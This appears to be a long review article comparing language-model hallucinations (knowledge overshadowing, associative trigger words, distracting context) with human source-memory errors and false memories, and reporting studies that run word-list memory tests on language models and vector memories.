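The researchers asked each question ten times, took the most common answer and sorted the results into five groups by overlap. As overlap rose, the models rated their confidence higher and their ten answers agreed more. Confidence ratings and agreement were the only signals the researchers could measure for GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, they also ran the detection methods from the surname experiment. All of these methods got worse as overlap rose, and in the group with the highest overlap, most were barely better than chance.

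One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model named the Association for Computing Machinery. The phrase "computer scientist" overlaps about eight times as much with the wrong society as with the right one (0.0785 versus 0.0099). Adve's name also overlaps more with the wrong society (0.0006 versus 0.0002), so the generic phrase may not be the only cue.

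This evidence is correlational. Questions with high overlap may also be easier or concern more famous subjects, and average confidence may be higher partly because more of the answers are right. A direct test would be to remove "computer scientist" from the question and check whether the answer changes.

### Frequent facts and rare ones

Knowledge overshadowing is an error in which a frequent fact displaces a rarer one that shares its background. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) defines it in terms of dominant knowledge, subordinate knowledge and the background common to both. In the Brontë case, Charlotte's authorship is dominant, Anne's is subordinate, and the surname is part of the background. If the training text had nine questions about Charlotte's novels for every one about Anne's, a model that used only the surname would answer "Charlotte" with 90% confidence. It would be right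 90% of the time, but wrong about every one of Anne's novels.

*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) tested five models, with 410 million to 7 billion parameters, after fine-tuning them on data with varying degrees of imbalance between common and rare facts. Errors became more frequent as the imbalance grew, even though the rare facts were in the training data. Larger models made more errors. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) confirmed the effect of relative frequency in models trained from scratch on artificial data, which allowed exact control of how often each fact appeared.

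In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) invented 50 pairs of people who shared several facts. They then trained existing models further, varying how much more often one person in a pair appeared with a shared fact. They measured how strongly that fact shifted a model's preference towards the person who had appeared with it more often.

| Model | Shift with equal exposure | Shift with the greatest imbalance |
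|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.002 | 0.064 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.013 | 0.564 |

The shift is measured as a difference in average log-probability per token. It grew in all three models, though by very different amounts, so frequency does affect preference. The models are small, and the researchers updated only the last four layers of each. The shift also doesn't measure the error rate, because a model errs only if the shift is large enough to change its choice.

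### Tracing an error to a few words

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, worked in the opposite direction, starting from a wrong answer and searching the prompt for the words that triggered it. They define the association between some words *s* in the prompt and some words *o* in the output as

Ψ(*o*, *s*) = ln [P(*o* | *s*) / P(*o*)].

If "Elton John" appeared in 1% of a model's outputs overall and in 20% of its outputs when the prompt mentioned *The Lion King*, the association would be ln(20%/1%) = ln 20 ≈ 3. The words don't have to be next to each other. On this account, a model gives a wrong answer when the prompt's associations with that answer outweigh its associations with the right one.

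A prompt given to Olmo-7B described a successful singer born in New York whose name starts with "El". Elvis Crespo fits this description. Adding that the singer had never watched *The Lion King* gave no reason to choose Elton John, but the film's name made the model more likely to answer "Elton John". He wrote songs for the film but wasn't born in New York.

To find such triggers, Sun and colleagues repeatedly replaced random parts of the prompt and looked for the words whose presence best predicted the wrong output. They then kept the half of the prompt's tokens that this search had picked and replaced the rest with other text. The same wrong output reappeared 46.5% of the time in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 42.5% of the time in Olmo-7B, compared with 19.8% and 27.5% when the best rival method picked the tokens. On questions about scientific references, the rates with their method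 were 30.1% for Llama and 48.4% for Olmo. These rates measure how often the selected tokens reproduce an error that has already occurred, not how often they cause errors in ordinary use.

When given only a link to a paper and asked for a summary, GPT-4o confidently described a different, very well-known paper, "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization". It named the same paper when researchers placed fragments of the link in random characters or a story about a cat.

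Olmo's training text is public, so Sun and colleagues could check where its triggers came from. They searched roughly 400 million documents and counted how often the wrong output appeared in those that contained the trigger. This rate had a correlation of 0.72 with how reliably the trigger reproduced the error, which suggests that much of the effect of these prompt words comes from the training text.

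### Cues placed in the prompt

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) found in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* that GPT-2 correctly placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris, but answered "Chicago" when they added the true statement "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" to the prompt. LLaMA-2-7B made the same mistake only after eight repetitions of the statement.

They repeated the test on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 statements, each with a true and a false completion. Before a statement such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", they placed up to five copies of "Do not think of Guam". In GPT-2, Gemma and LLaMA-2-7B, the false completion was more probable than the true one more often with one copy than with none, and more often still with further copies. Mentioning a related word, such as "France" when the false answer was "French", also had an effect, so the models weren't only copying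 the false answer from the prompt. The score only compares the probabilities of the two completions, however, and the model's actual answer could be neither of them.

Later work calls part of this effect contextual entrainment. According to *When Context Misleads* (2026), Niu and colleagues found in 2025 that models give higher probability to words that appear in the prompt, even irrelevant ones.

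*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of added sentence. The table shows how each changed the logit, or raw score, of "Berlin" as the next word after "The capital of Germany is". The last column is illustrative and assumes that Berlin starts with a probability of 90% and that the scores of all other words stay the same.

| Added sentence | Change in Berlin's score | Probability of Berlin |
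|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90% |
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 | 99.9% |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 | 98% |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 | 88% |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 | 75% |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 | 47% |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 | 40% |

The longer sentence about computers lowers Berlin's score almost as much as the false statement about Munich does. The false statement would cause more errors in practice because it also makes the model more likely to name another city as the capital.

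In five open models with up to 8 billion parameters, Kukreja and colleagues found that an irrelevant sentence left the information stored at the subject's name largely intact. But some attention heads later shifted part of their attention from the question to the added sentence. They then promoted words related to that sentence and gave the right answer less support. So an irrelevant cue can directly weaken the right answer as well as add a competing one.

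A false statement differs from a mere cue because a model may be right to believe a document over its own memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested how readily 31 models do this, using false claims such as a wrong capital city. Replacing a bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability of the false answer in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points.

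*From Architecture to Output* (2026) tested models on a 31-line text containing a false fact that contradicted the answer they would otherwise have given. Nine models that use attention repeated the false fact in 91.1% of cases on average. Five state-space models, which compress earlier text into a running summary instead of looking back at it, did so in 52.9%. But removing attention did not fix errors of recall. Without any planted text, two models trained on the same data, one of each type, each answered only 3 of 200 questions about obscure facts correctly.

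### When the cue points to the right answer

The same cues can also prevent errors. When Jiang and colleagues replaced "Do not think of Guam" with "Do not think of Paris", the true completion became more likely to be chosen. In the example from Kukreja and colleagues, stating the capital of France helped the model name the capital of Germany, even though "Paris" is a wrong answer, probably because the sentence demonstrates the task. Associative cues therefore raise error rates when the strongest link leads to the wrong answer, which may not be the case for most questions about a well-known subject.

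Blocking harmful cues without losing helpful ones is therefore difficult. When an added distracting sentence lowered the right answer's score, Kukreja and colleagues reversed 41% to 90% of the drop by restoring the output of the model's middle layers to what it had been without the sentence. The same intervention removed 45% to 87% of the benefit of an added sentence that contained the answer. A narrower intervention, which stopped about ten attention heads from attending to the added text, was more selective. It recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractions across four tasks and kept most of the benefit of useful text.

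Tong and colleagues found that a cue's strength is a poor sign of an error. They asked models to choose between two scientists who fitted a description, then neutralised one keyword in it, such as an award. This moved the preference between the two candidates by 0.453 on average when the model had been wrong and by 0.500 when it had been right. Cues conflicted more often in the errors, with two keywords favouring different candidates in 19.3% of pairs when the answer was wrong and 13.7% when it was right.

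In one example from Tong and colleagues, the model had to choose which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, was linked to Warner Bros. Records but not to an act called the All-Stars. The correct answer was Stewart, because Clapton was linked to the All-Stars, but the model picked Clapton. They suggest that the model had learned to associate the record label more strongly with Clapton, although it fits both men.

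They turned this into a test for errors that removes the most influential keyword and has the model answer again. If the first answer was wrong, the model often gives the right one. If it was right, the model tends to become unsure instead of switching firmly to the other candidate. On questions whose facts the models knew, the test separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.910, far above the 0.48 to 0.69 that Cheang and colleagues found for associated errors on LLaMA. However, the two results come from different questions, and choosing between two named candidates is easier to probe than open recall. To use the method on a question such as who wrote *The Tenant of Wildfell Hall*, a developer would first have to think of a plausible rival to the model's answer.

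## Source-memory errors in people

People also confidently name the wrong source for things they remember. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives a trivial example, telling a joke to the person you heard it from, and a serious one, mistaking a memory of a dream for a memory of a real event.

### How people infer a source

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) gives the standard account of this judgement. In its framework, people infer a memory's source from the qualities of the memory, such as its sounds, images, setting and emotions, and from what they consider plausible, because the memory has no label that names its source.

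People make most of these inferences quickly, but they can also reason more slowly and apply a stricter criterion (Dolgoarshinnaia and Martin-Luengo, 2021, *False Memories in Native and Foreign Languages*). How strict they are varies with the situation.

Suppose a friend tells Maya over lunch that a museum has found a lost letter by Anne Brontë. A month later, Maya says she read about it in the newspaper. The error could arise as follows:

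1. At lunch, Maya concentrates on the story and stores little about her friend's voice or the restaurant. She also imagines what the letter looks like.
2. A month later, the story and the image come back easily, but the lunch doesn't.
3. The image is vivid, which is more typical of something she has seen than of something she has heard.
4. Her newspaper often covers museums, so it is a plausible source.
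5. The conversation is casual, so she doesn't check further and says, "I read it in the paper."

Each inference is reasonable and would often lead to the right source. A slower check, such as trying to recall the headline, might have exposed the error because no headline would have come to mind.

Experiments support the idea that people use the qualities of a memory as evidence of its source. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* (Huang and Shanks, 2021) describes a study by Kelley and colleagues in which people saw some words and heard others. They later tried to identify briefly flashed words and said whether they had seen each one before, heard it before or neither. They were more likely to answer "seen" for words they identified, even when they had only heard the word or it was new. They apparently took ease of reading as a sign that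 they had read the word before.

Ease of processing isn't always misleading. In their first experiment, Huang and Shanks showed 48 people words in different print sizes and screen positions, then tested them with words that gradually became visible. People identified words faster when they also remembered the source correctly, though this correlation doesn't show that the ease helped them remember it.

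If people confuse sources because the sources are similar, they should make errors in both directions. Neszmélyi and Pfister (2024), in *Observation inflation as source confusion*, tested this with people who moved pictures of objects into a box themselves or watched an artificial partner do it. People claimed the partner's actions as their own about as often as they attributed their own actions to the partner. This result counts against the main earlier explanation of the first error, a special tendency to take over other people's actions. However, all the actions used the same drag-and-drop movement, so the two sources were probably harder to tell apart than in daily life.

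Psychologists have also linked source errors to hallucinations in the original sense of the word, such as hearing a voice when nobody is speaking. *Correlates of Hallucinatory Experiences in the General Population* (Moseley, Aleman and colleagues, 2021) tested this link in 1,394 people. Participants heard some words and imagined hearing others, then tried to remember which were which. Those who mistook more imagined words for real ones did not report more hallucinatory experiences. Earlier studies, often with small samples, had found mixed results. This study was large, and the researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance. It provides little evidence about patients with psychosis, but good evidence that in most people source errors are ordinary failures of memory.

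### Separating memory from guessing

A wrong attribution can come from a forgotten source, a biased guess or both. *A novel paradigm to assess storage of sources in memory* (Symeonidou and Kuhlmann, 2021) describes the standard test, in which people study items from different sources and later see them mixed with new items, without any sign of the source. They answer "source A", "source B" or "new" for each item. A multinomial model then represents each answer as the result of a chain of events, each with its own probability.

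| Symbol | Probability that a person… | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *D* | recognises a studied item | 0.7 |
| *d* | remembers the source of an item they recognise | 0.4 |
| *a* | guesses "A" for a recognised item whose source they don't remember | 0.2 |
| *b* | guesses that an item they don't recognise is old | 0.3 |
| *g* | guesses "A" after guessing that an item is old | 0.2 |

For an item from source A, the probability of the right answer is

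P("A") = *D*·*d* + *D*(1 − *d*)·*a* + (1 − *D*)·*b*·*g*.

The first term covers people who remember both the item and its source. The second covers those who recognise the item but guess its source, and the third covers those who guess both.

Suppose people study 100 lines by Anne Brontë (source A) and 100 by Charlotte. They remember both sets equally well, but when unsure they guess Charlotte, the better-known sister, 80% of the time. For Anne's lines,

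P("Anne") = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.382,

P("Charlotte") = 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.408.

They call the other 21% new, so they credit more of Anne's lines to Charlotte than to Anne. The same calculation for the other lines gives the full set of replies.

| True author | "Anne" | "Charlotte" | "New" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne | 38.2% | 40.8% | 21% |
| Charlotte | 10.2% | 68.8% | 21% |
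| Neither (new line) | 6% | 24% | 70% |

*D* and *d* are the same for both sisters, so the much higher share of right answers for Charlotte doesn't mean that people remember her better as a source. If people guessed each sister half the time, they would credit 25.5% of Anne's lines to Charlotte. The bias toward Charlotte therefore adds about 15 wrong attributions per 100 of Anne's lines and prevents 15 per 100 of Charlotte's. If most of the lines were by Charlotte, the bias would improve the overall score.

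Researchers estimate the five probabilities from people's replies. Any source named for a new line must be a guess. People call 30% of new lines old, so *b* is 0.3, and they credit a fifth of those to Anne, so *g* is 0.2. The share of studied lines they call new, 21%, equals (1 − *D*)(1 − *b*), so *D* is 0.7. The rates of correct answers for the two authors then give two equations for the remaining unknowns, with the solution *d* = 0.4 and *a* = 0.2. This calculation assumes that *D* and *d* are the same for both authors, which researchers would need to check in a real experiment.

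The model also assumes that people either remember a source or have no information about it. Huang and Shanks cite evidence that vague information, such as whether an item was pleasant, can help people identify a source. Such partial memories don't clearly belong to either *d* or *a*, so the estimates describe people's replies better than their memories.

### Remembering words that nobody said

Roediger and McDermott (1995) reported the best-known experiments on associative cues in people in *Creating False Memories*, developing a method that James Deese had published in 1959. They read out lists of words associated with a missing word, called the critical lure. For the list "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream", the critical lure is "sleep".

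In the first experiment, 36 students heard six lists of 12 words. After each list, they wrote down the words they remembered, with instructions not to guess. They recalled 65% of the studied words and falsely recalled the critical lure for 40% of the lists, about as often as they recalled words from the middle of a list. They wrote down any other wrong word for only 14% of the lists, so they weren't guessing freely. Of the false recalls of the lure, 63% fell in the last fifth of a student's answers and only 2% in the first fifth.

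The students then took a recognition test on all six lists.

| Word in the test | Judged old | Judged old and "sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Studied | 86% | 75% |
| Critical lure | 84% | 58% |
| Weakly related, not studied | 21% | Near 0% |
| Unrelated, not studied | 2% | Near 0% |

The test had 12 studied words and six critical lures, so at these rates about 28% of the "sure" responses were wrong. Without the critical lures, almost all "sure" responses would have been right.

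In the second experiment, 30 students heard 16 lists of 15 words. They recalled the words after eight of the lists and did arithmetic after the other eight. They falsely recalled the lure for 55% of the lists they recalled. The researchers had replaced one student who worked out the purpose of the lists and never recalled a lure; including her would have lowered the rate to about 53%. In the final test, the students also reported whether they remembered hearing each word or only knew that it had been on a list.

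| Condition | Studied words judged old | Critical lures judged old | Share of these lures "remembered" |
|---|---|---|---|
| List recalled earlier | 79% | 81% | 72% |
| Arithmetic instead of recall | 65% | 72% | 53% |
| List never heard | 11% | 16% | Less than half |

Students rarely judged a lure old when they had not heard its list, which rules out the explanation that lures seem familiar even without the list. Recalling a list strengthened both true and false memories. When students had written down a lure, they later judged it old 93% of the time.

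One explanation is a source-monitoring error. A student who hears "bed, rest, awake" may think of "sleep" and later mistake the thought for a word they heard. Another is that the list activates "sleep" in memory without the student consciously thinking of it. Roediger and McDermott suggest that the high rate of "remember" responses may favour the first explanation, because a merely familiar word should produce "know" responses.

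The direction of the association matters too. Deese found a correlation of 0.87 between how often people falsely recalled a lure and how often the list words brought it to mind in a separate test. In his experiment, nobody falsely recalled "butterfly", the lure for one well-known list, because the words on that list didn't bring it to mind. In Stadler, Roediger and McDermott's *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, false recall and recognition varied greatly across 36 lists, even though all were designed to produce these errors. The 40% and 55% therefore depend on the choice of lists and aren't estimates of how often people misremember in general.

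### Familiar names and expected sources

A feeling of familiarity can persist after people forget what caused it. In *Becoming Famous Overnight*, Jacoby, Brown and colleagues (1989) had participants read nonfamous names and then judge whether various names were famous. Participants mistook some of the names they had read for famous ones when tested 24 hours later, but not when tested immediately.

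The delay probably mattered because the memory of reading a name faded faster than the name's familiarity. People may attribute that familiarity to fame if they don't remember that it came from the list. In related experiments, dividing people's attention made them much worse at recognising names from the list but left the effect on fame judgements intact.

Stereotypes also affect how people interpret familiarity. The psychologist Mahzarin Banaji adapted the fame test by having participants pronounce 72 names of famous and nonfamous men and women. After 24 or 48 hours, they judged the fame of these names and 72 new ones, and called men famous more often than women. The analysis separated how well people could tell famous names from others and how much evidence they needed before answering "famous". The bias came from the evidence they required, which was lower for familiar male names than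 for familiar female ones. Guessing Charlotte in the Brontë example is similar, because an expectation substitutes for missing evidence.

Expectations also affect eyewitness reports. Dolgoarshinnaia and Martin-Luengo cite findings that people accept false details more readily when the details fit their expectations of an event. In their own experiment, 56 Russian–English bilinguals watched a one-minute video of a car robbery and then read two witness reports, one in Russian and one in English, each containing five false details. Participants had to say whether each detail had appeared in the video and which report, if either, had mentioned it.

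The language of a report did not affect how many false details people accepted. But they identified the English report as a source more accurately than the Russian one, and when they misattributed a false detail, they chose the Russian report more often than "neither". In terms of the multinomial model, they may have remembered the English source better (a higher *d*) and guessed Russian when they could not remember the source. The researchers compared only proportions of responses, so this remains a possible explanation.

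### Deciding whether to answer

People can avoid some errors by saying "I don't remember". *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) describes a model in which a person finds the best answer they can and estimates the probability that it is right. They give the answer if this probability reaches a criterion, which depends on the gain from a right answer and the loss from a wrong one. The criterion has the same role as the correctness threshold in test scoring.

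Koriat and Goldsmith tested the model by giving 71 students 60 general-knowledge questions, either in open form (recall) or with five options. The students first had to answer every question and rate their confidence (forced report). They then retook the test but could skip questions (free report). One group gained one shekel for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, based on a random sample of 15 questions. The other group gained one shekel for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong answer, based on every answer they gave.

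The table gives selective risk, the share of the answers given that were wrong.

| Format and report | Right answers per 100 questions | Selective risk | Estimated criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, forced | 46.7 | 53.3% | None |
| Recall, free, lose 1 | 38.0 | 23.6% | 50% |
| Recall, free, lose 10 | 38.5 | 11.9% | 80% |
| Five options, forced | 63.5 | 36.5% | None |
| Five options, free, lose 1 | 47.3 | 15.6% | 71% |
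| Five options, free, lose 10 | 43.6 | 8.9% | 88% |

With the smaller penalty, letting students skip questions in the recall test removed roughly 42 wrong answers and about 9 right ones per 100 questions. When questions had five options, it removed about 28 wrong answers and 16 right ones. Confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better in recall, where students could often tell that they had no idea. With five options, even a blind guess is right 20% of the time.

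As the criterion rose, students gave up more right answers for each error they avoided. The students with the larger penalty happened to know more, so the table understates how many right answers they gave up. After adjusting for this difference, Koriat and Goldsmith found that the larger penalty lowered selective risk from 18.6% to 11.3% and right answers from 44.6 to 39.1 per 100 questions. With this larger penalty, students gave up about one more right answer for each additional wrong one they avoided.

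The students clearly set a higher criterion when the penalty was larger. Their estimated criteria averaged 61% for a penalty of 1 and 84% for a penalty of 10, while the best criteria are 50% and 91%. The two groups with the larger penalty were right on 88.1% and 91.1% of the answers they gave, so on average they roughly broke even at best. The researchers had promised that nobody would have to pay any losses, which made the real penalty milder than the stated one and may explain why these groups' criteria were too low.

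In an earlier study by Koriat and Goldsmith, participants lost all their winnings if they gave a single wrong answer, and a quarter of them made no errors. Rewarding people for recalling more usually doesn't have a comparable effect. Students in the 1996 experiment changed only about 1% of their answers between the two tests, so nearly all the improvement came from withholding answers.

Psychologists disagree about how to model these decisions. Koriat and Goldsmith argued that standard signal detection theory doesn't fit free report, because it treats the strength of a memory and a person's ability to judge it as the same thing. *No Special K!* (2007) nevertheless applied a version called type-2 signal detection theory, which measures how well people tell their own right answers from their wrong ones, to questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. One of the penalties for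 a wrong answer was 0.25 points, for which the best confidence threshold for answering is 20%, the chance of guessing correctly among five options.

### When confidence is a good guide

On ordinary questions, confidence is a good guide to whether an answer is right. In Koriat and Goldsmith's first experiment, students' average confidence was 50% in recall and 67% when they chose among five options, each three points above the share they got right. The rank correlation (gamma) between confidence and correctness was 0.87 in recall and 0.68 with five options. A gamma of 0.87 means that when a right and a wrong answer had different confidence ratings, the right one had the higher rating about 93% of the time.

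People's decisions to answer followed their confidence even more closely, with gammas of 0.97 and 0.93. They therefore relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified, presumably because they had no better basis for deciding.

Koriat and Goldsmith's second experiment shows what happens when confidence is misleading. They gave 30 students a mixture of standard questions, very hard ones and "deceptive" ones that bring a wrong answer to mind. For example, many people confidently say that the capital of Australia is Sydney instead of Canberra. The penalty for an error was 1. So that the deceptive questions wouldn't simply be harder than the questions they were compared with, the researchers combined standard and very hard questions into a set with almost the same share of right answers in forced report.

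| Questions | Right answers per 100, forced | Right answers per 100, free | Selective risk, free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.9 | 22.3 | 25% |
| Deceptive | 11.8 | 7.6 | 79% |
| Standard and very hard | 11.2 | 8.6 | 37% |

Average confidence was almost the same for standard and deceptive questions (31% and 32%), and so was the estimated criterion (68% and 63%). But the gamma between confidence and correctness fell from 0.90 to 0.26. Students used much the same rule on deceptive questions as on standard ones, but most of the answers they gave were wrong. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this, because students knew equally few answers in the combined set but withheld far more of their errors.

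Events after learning can also raise confidence without improving memory. Koriat and Goldsmith cite a study in which misleading information led witnesses to report with high confidence that they had seen three perpetrators when there had been two. In another, people who saw extra pictures similar to those they had studied were more confident on a later test but did worse. Kelley and Lindsay showed people possible answers before asking them general-knowledge questions. Those answers then came to mind more easily, and people trusted them more whether they were right or wrong.

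Familiarity has a similar effect when no answer comes to mind. The feeling of knowing is the sense that one would recognise an answer one can't recall. Koriat and Goldsmith cite experiments by Reder and Ritter and by Schwartz and Metcalfe in which seeing parts of a question in advance raised people's feeling of knowing, even when it didn't help them remember the answer. A reader who has recently seen the title *The Tenant of Wildfell Hall* several times might therefore feel close to recalling its author without having learned anything about her.

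Koriat (1993) offers a different explanation, in which the feeling of knowing depends on how much related information comes to mind while a person searches for the answer. People can't separately check whether the answer is in memory, so wrong information can strengthen the feeling as much as right information. The feeling is usually a useful guide because most of what comes to mind is right, but it isn't on deceptive questions. When people couldn't recall the answer to a deceptive question, a stronger feeling of knowing didn't make them more likely to recognise it later, and on some questions it made them less likely to.

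## Models and people on the same memory tasks

Researchers have given language models several of the memory tests psychologists devised for people. The easiest to adapt is the word-list test, in which a list such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream" leads people to remember "sleep", a related word that was not on the list (the critical lure). A model receives the list in its prompt and then answers whether particular words were on it. The list is still in the prompt when the model answers, whereas people have to answer from memory.

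### Word lists in the prompt

The clearest results come from *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* by de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025). They put 12 word lists in the first message and asked about 168 words in later messages. They tested each model with 30 differently worded prompts and had it answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

| Model | Critical lures accepted | Other unlisted words accepted | Listed words accepted |
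|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |

In an earlier study with the same lists, people accepted about 70% of the lures. The three larger models accepted almost none. Of the models, Qwen2 7B accepted the most, but it accepted other unlisted words just as often, so it tended to say yes in general. Only Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B made errors that depended on the lure's association with the list.

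*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) reports a small false-memory effect in GPT-4.1. After reading 120 words from eight lists, the model accepted every studied word, 11.4% of the lures and 5.3% of the other unstudied words. The resemblance to the human effect is slight, although Cao and colleagues call the result highly consistent with it. Roediger and McDermott's students accepted lures almost as often as studied words (84% and 86%), whereas GPT-4.1 accepted lures only 6 points more often than other unstudied words. Each run also included only eight lures, one per list. The two smaller models tested, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, rejected every lure.

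Some runs included a delay in which GPT-4.1 solved arithmetic problems, and it still recognised every studied word. The arithmetic gives a student's memory of the list time to fade, but for the model it only adds text after the list.

### Removing the exact record

Hybrid language models carry information from earlier text in two ways. Their attention layers keep a separate entry for every earlier token in the key-value cache. Their recurrent layers keep a single state of fixed size, a running summary that they update with each token. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) used this division to test what happens when a model has only the summary.

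They had each model process a list of 8 to 10 associated words and saved the cache and the recurrent state. In the recurrent-only mode, they deleted the cache and asked the model whether the exact word "sleep" had been in the list. Attention still worked normally within the question but could no longer reach the list. As a neutral control, they asked about an absent word after a list of words unrelated to it.

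| Model, recurrent-only mode | Critical lures accepted | Neutral absent words accepted | Listed words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87% | 10% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89% | 1% | 93% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 45% | 0% | 72% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 99% | 18% | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29% | 1% | 48% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 72% | 0% | 100% |

With both the cache and the recurrent state, none of the six models accepted any lures. The neutral control shows that deleting the cache did not just make the models accept every word. Falcon-H1-7B is a doubtful case, because with only the cache it accepted 60% of lures and 56% of neutral words, which suggests that the intervention impaired it more generally. Qwen3.5-27B had the lowest lure rate, but it also rejected half of the words that were on the list.

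This is much closer to human behaviour than anything the complete models did. Three of the six models accepted lures almost as often as listed words, as Roediger and McDermott's students did. The summary seems to preserve what the list was about but not which words it contained. Without the cache, the models almost never returned a particular item from a short list or dictionary, although they could with it. Like people, they also tended to accept new words made from parts of listed words, such as "sunlight" after a list containing "sunflower" and "moonlight". Qwen3.5-4B accepted 32% of such combinations, compared with 18% and 5% when the list contained only one of the two parts.

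Deleting the cache creates a state that never occurs in normal use, so the disruption could have caused some of the false acceptances. To address this objection, Afendulev and colleagues combined the cache from one complete text with the recurrent state from another. The models then replied with facts from the first text in the language of the second. This result supports the general claim that the cache and the recurrent state have different roles, but the test did not include the word lists.

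### Lures in a vector memory

Many systems with search use a vector memory, which turns each stored text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It compares two vectors *u* and *v* by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|).

To run the word-list test on a model, researchers set a similarity threshold and count any word above it as remembered. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) ran the test on the model BGE-large with 24 lists of 15 words. At a threshold of 0.82, 14 of the 24 critical lures (0.583) counted as remembered, and no unrelated words did. They compare the lure rate with about 0.55 in people.

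A follow-up, *The Price of Meaning* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026), reports the same rate for the same model, again with no unrelated words accepted, but gives the threshold as 0.864. If both studies calculated similarity in the same way, both thresholds can be right only if none of the 24 lures scored between 0.82 and 0.864, since the higher threshold would reject any that did. The calculations may have differed, since the follow-up compares each lure with the average vector of its list, while the original describes its score only as raw cosine similarity.

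The lower threshold fits the published method better because both papers describe trying thresholds in steps of 0.01, which would include 0.82 but not 0.864. Neither paper explains the difference, so confirming either value would require rerunning the code.

The match with people is weaker evidence than it looks, whichever threshold is right. Roediger and McDermott's 55% is the rate at which students wrote down the lure when recalling a list. Accepting or rejecting a given word is a recognition test, and in the same experiment students accepted 72% to 81% of the lures for lists they had heard. The vector memory's rate also has a standard error of about 10 points, because there were only 24 lists, and it depends heavily on the model that produces the vectors. A graph-based memory that used a smaller model, MiniLM, accepted only 5 of the 24 lures.

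The result shows that similarity of meaning is enough to produce this error. One explanation of the error in people is that they think of "sleep" while learning the list and later mistake the thought for a word they received. A vector memory can't do this, but the explanation may still be right for people. A better test of whether the cause is the same would be to check whether the lists that produce the error in the vector memory are also the ones that fool the most people, since published norms show large differences between lists.

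Barman and colleagues also prove that adjusting the threshold can't always solve the problem. Suppose the lure's vector *c* is a weighted average of the studied words' vectors, *c* = Σ *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, with positive weights that add up to 1. If the memory scores a word by its product with some fixed vector *w*, then

*w* · *c* = Σ *a*ᵢ(*w* · *x*ᵢ) ≥ the lowest score of any studied word.

Any threshold low enough to accept every studied word therefore accepts the lure too. Barman and colleagues report that all 24 lures are close enough to such an average for a slightly looser version of the theorem to apply, yet the memory rejected 10 of them. If that version applies, the memory must also have rejected, or only barely accepted, at least one studied word from each of the lists for those 10 lures.

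When the researchers put the same lists in the prompt of a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, it rejected every lure. They attribute this to the prompt, which is an exact record separate from the model's representation of meaning. People have no such record, and on this account their source monitoring must rely on the same blurred memories that caused the confusion. The researchers declare financial interests in Dynamis Labs, the company whose account hosts the code.

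### The fan effect

People take longer to verify a fact about someone when they have learned many other facts about that person. Suppose they learn that the doctor is in the bank, the lawyer is in the park and the lawyer is in the church. They will be slower to confirm that the lawyer is in the park than that the doctor is in the bank. Psychologists call the number of facts attached to a person or place the "fan" of that person or place. When people have studied the facts only briefly, a higher fan can also make them less accurate.

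A standard test mixes studied pairs with recombined ones, such as "The doctor is in the park", whose halves are both familiar but were not studied together. Cao and colleagues ran it on GPT-4.1 using made-up names for objects and locations, which the model could not have known from training. Each of the five runs had 980 studied and 980 recombined pairs. They compared the results with those of two human studies, Wickelgren and Corbett (1977) and Reder and Ross (1983).

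| Participants | Fan | Studied pairs accepted | Recombined pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Wickelgren and Corbett | 1 → 2 | 98% → 90% | 3% → 7% |
| People, Reder and Ross | 1 → 4 | No consistent decline | 9% → 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 → 20 | 97.0% → 98.8% | 16.9% → 52.5% |

False acceptances rose with fan in all three, although in GPT-4.1 the increase began only at a fan of 3. In a smaller test with 32 pairs of people and places, the model's accuracy fell from 99.1% at a fan of 1 to 91.5% at a fan of 2. Response times, the classic measure in people, have no obvious equivalent in a model that gives a one-word answer.

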